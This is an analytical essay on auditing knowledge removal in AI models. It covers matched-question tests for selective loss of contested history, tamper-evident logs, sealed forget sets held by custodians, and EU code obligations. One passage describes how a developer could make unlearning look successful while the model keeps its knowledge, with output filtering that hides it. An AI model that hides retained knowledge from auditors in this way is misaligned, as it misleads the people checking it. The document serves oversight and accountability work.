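Signatories to the EU code must let an adequate number of outside evaluators test the most capable released version of a model and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. If the less restricted version describes a massacre and the released one doesn't, the released model has probably learned to suppress the subject. But the two versions normally share the same pretraining, so knowledge filtered out of the pretraining data would be missing from both. The access is also meant for work on systemic risks, so a historian might not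 qualify.

### A worked example with matched questions

Suppose the auditor writes 200 questions about contested events and 200 about uncontested ones, paired so that the questions are similar in form and the events received about equal newspaper coverage. Before the removal, the model answers 80% of each group correctly. Afterward, it answers 52% of the questions about contested events correctly and 78% of those about uncontested ones.

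The drop of two points on uncontested events is an estimate of the general damage. The excess loss on contested events is therefore

$$(80-52)-(80-78)=26\text{ points.}$$

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, depends on the four percentages and on the number of questions. Treating the four sets of answers as independent samples, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20+0.52\times0.48+0.80\times0.20+0.78\times0.22}{200}}\approx 0.061,$$

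or about six points. The excess loss is more than four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 38 points.

The samples aren't independent, so the true standard error may be smaller or larger than six points. Because both versions answer the same questions, it would be only about three points if no answer changed from wrong to right. But answers about the same event tend to be right or wrong together, which increases the error. If the 200 questions in each group covered only 20 events, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same event, the standard error would rise from six points to about twelve. Asking one question about each of 200 events therefore gives much better evidence than asking ten about each of 20.

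The auditor should also look at what replaced the correct answers. These invented counts fit the same percentages:

| Answer | Contested, before | Contested, after | Uncontested, before | Uncontested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 104 | 160 | 156 |
| Refusal | 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Omission | 26 | 34 | 25 | 28 |
| False account | 12 | 48 | 13 | 14 |

In this example, false accounts of contested events rose from 6% to 24%, while refusals rose from 1% to 7%. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss most of the change in the model's behavior.

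The calculation shows that the model lost contested history selectively, but not why. A government may have asked for the removal, or an overly broad biosecurity filter may have removed everything related to pathogens, including some events that governments happen to dispute. The contested events may also have been rarer in the training text despite similar newspaper coverage, and rare facts are easier to remove.

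The auditor can narrow this down by also testing the model on uncontested events close to the hazard, such as epidemics known to be natural. If the model fails on those as well, the removal was probably too broad, as the *Deep Ignorance* filter was. If the model can still answer questions about the natural epidemics but not about the military leak, closeness to the hazard is a poor explanation for the gap. The auditor then has good reason to check the removal's written purpose and ask who approved the forget set.

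### Logs, custodians and preserved copies

Records are useful only if the developer can't quietly rewrite them. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function $H$, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can practically find a different text with the same fingerprint. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry in the log, its fingerprint is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry. Suppose the developer gives an outside body the fingerprint of entry 40 in June and edits entry 12 in September. Every fingerprint from the twelfth onwards then changes, and the fortieth no longer matches the outside body's copy. Signatories of the EU code must protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", which is a weaker standard because a dishonest developer's alterations are intended.

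The forget set for a biosecurity removal is too dangerous to publish, so an independent custodian should hold it under seal. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the set to prove later that nobody has swapped it. This should be a single fingerprint calculated from the whole set and a secret random number. If the developer published a fingerprint for each document, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all the papers in PubMed and see which ones matched.

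An auditor who has both versions of a model but not the forget set can still infer some of what was deleted. Gulati and Wunder compared how well the two versions predicted each record, and this ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly. But deleted records are usually rare. Gulati and Wunder estimated that, with one deleted record for every hundred others, only 37% to 79% of the records flagged by their two best methods would have been deleted. Flagged records would therefore be leads to investigate, not proof of deletion. These results also come from models retrained without the deleted records, so they may not hold for ordinary unlearning.

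The developer should also keep a copy of the model from before the removal. The copy is cheap to store, since a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, but it is harder to secure because it still contains the hazardous knowledge. Under the EU code, a developer must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. This rule is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to delete the copy that an auditor would need most.

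For filtered training data, the auditor instead needs manifests from before and after filtering, the filter itself, and the dropped documents or at least a way to find them. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) describes the training data of its open model Apertus 1.5, about 17 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, as fully transparent and reproducible. Detailed records are therefore possible at large scale, at least for a developer who uses public data.

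Every removal should have a review date. A developer who trains a new model every few months will probably reuse the old filter, and nobody may remember why it contains a particular term. A review before each major model would require somebody to justify the filter again.

People who notice a gap also need somewhere to complain. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool for the public and a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. Both tools cover alleged violations of the AI Act, and a model that lacks information about a massacre doesn't obviously violate it. A proper appeals body would accept complaints about missing history, have an auditor run matched questions, and publish its decision by a deadline.

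### If the developer is dishonest

Many of these safeguards fail if the developer lies from the start. The developer may leave a removal out of the log, give the custodian a forget set that was never used, or present a copy of the model made after the removal as an earlier one.

The developer's own test results are particularly weak evidence. A developer can choose which results to publish, and it can exploit weaknesses that Xue and colleagues describe in some verification methods to pass while keeping the data. A system proposed by Tiwary and colleagues shows how misleading such results could be. The original model still drafts the answers, and a program discards drafts that contain the supposedly forgotten material. On their measures of evidence and leakage, the system did about as well as a retrained model, even though the original model kept all its knowledge.

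The custodian can catch some of this by repeating the removal. The custodian runs the logged procedure on the preserved copy, using the sealed forget set, and checks whether the result closely matches the released model. Unlearning is often short enough to repeat. Gulati and Wunder, for example, used at most 100 training steps. If the developer handed over the wrong forget set, the two models should differ. But the check can't detect anything the developer removed before making the preserved copy, and if the developer filtered the training data instead, repeating the removal means training the whole model again.

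Auditors must also test the same model the public uses. For downloadable models, the EU's documentation form suggests a fingerprint of the files as evidence of authenticity, and anyone with the files could check it. For a chat service, the form suggests a web address, but that doesn't show which model is answering. Auditors should therefore ask some of their questions through ordinary accounts without identifying themselves.

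Questions of this kind, archives that other people control, and employees who are willing to talk are the safeguards that depend least on the developer's honesty. They are also the most likely to work against a developer who has planned for an audit.

### Objections

An audit could help attackers by revealing what the developer considers dangerous, which is a good reason to seal the forget set and describe hazardous subjects only broadly in public. This risk doesn't justify keeping the results on history secret, because reporting that a model can still name the office that took the hospital records doesn't help anyone make anthrax.

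The EU code offers a reasonable compromise. It requires developers to publish a disclosure procedure for outside evaluators and normally limits delays in publishing the evaluators' findings to 30 business days. Developers can delay longer only when exceptionally necessary, for example if publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

State control is a harder problem. If a government that wants to hide a massacre supervises both the developer and the auditor, the audit may do more harm than good, because the government can cite it as proof that nothing is missing. Sharing custody of the forget set across borders would help. A developer could encrypt it and divide the key among five institutions in different countries, so that any three could open it together. Then neither a single government could block an inspection nor one careless custodian leak the set. A government that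 controls the developer could still forbid this arrangement.

Outsiders still have some influence in that case, because the EU's rules apply to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have all published training summaries, which are poor but didn't exist a few years ago. The EU's institutions shouldn't be the only judges, since the AI Office is part of the European Commission and a European government might one day want something removed from models too.

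Reviewers will also disagree about history. The auditor can reduce this by asking mostly about documented facts, such as the date of an order or the name on a court record, and by citing a source for each expected answer. For a disputed death toll, any figure within the range that serious researchers defend should count as correct. Choosing which events count as contested is a political decision, so the auditor should accept suggestions from several sides and publish results for each event separately, so that readers can leave out any event they reject.

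Comparing matched questions can also work despite a fair amount of bad grading. If graders mark 10% of answers wrongly at random, a true accuracy of $p$ appears as $0.1+0.8p$. The excess loss in the example would then shrink from 26 points to about 21, so random mistakes tend to hide a selective loss rather than create one. A grader who is consistently harsh about contested events would mark both versions of the model harshly. Much of that bias would cancel out, but only if the grader doesn't know which version gave which answer.

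Finally, audits cost money. Asking 400 questions of two versions of a model in five languages produces 4,000 answers. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, grading takes about 270 hours, plus the time to write and translate the questions. A large developer can afford this, but a university group releasing a small model might not be able to. Tests that need no retraining take little computing time. Gulati and Wunder's comparison of two versions took 0.067 seconds per record on one graphics card, so 100,000 records would take less than two hours, although their models were small.

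Retraining a reference model takes more computing than any other part of the audit. Xue and colleagues describe a way to reduce the computing needed for exact deletion. A developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. To delete fifty articles from one part, the developer retrains only that part's model. But reports of a famous massacre would be in every part, so deleting them would mean retraining every model, and the method would save little for the best-known history. An auditor should start with the text questions and ask for evidence that takes more work to produce only if the answers justify it.

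### Criteria for an audit

| Criterion | Question it answers | Access the auditor needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific written purpose, with the names of those who requested and approved the removal | Was the removal justified? | Internal documents | Proposal |
| A hazard assessment | Was the removal justified? | The developer's confidential risk report | Part of the EU code for the most capable models |
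| A forget set that matches its description | Which subject did the removal affect? | The sealed set, through a custodian | Proposal |
| No excess loss on matched questions, in any language tested | Which subject did the removal affect? | Text answers from the old and new versions | Researchers use similar tests, but no rule requires them |
| Refusals that match the developer's declared list | Is the knowledge gone or hidden, and which subject did the removal affect? | The list, and text answers from the released and least restricted versions | The EU code covers the list and some access |
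| Probe and relearning results consistent with the developer's claim | Is the knowledge gone or hidden? | The weights, an earlier checkpoint and, ideally, a model that never had the knowledge | Research only |
| A repeat of the unlearning that reproduces the released model | Which subject did the removal affect? | The earlier checkpoint, both sets of texts, the settings and the released weights | Proposal |
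| Training data records that account for dropped documents | Which subject did the filter affect? | The manifests, the filter and an independent archive | Some open developers publish detailed records |
| A tamper-evident log, a review date and an appeal | Was the removal justified, and is it still? | The log, and fingerprints held by an outside body | Mostly proposals, though the EU has complaint and whistleblower tools |
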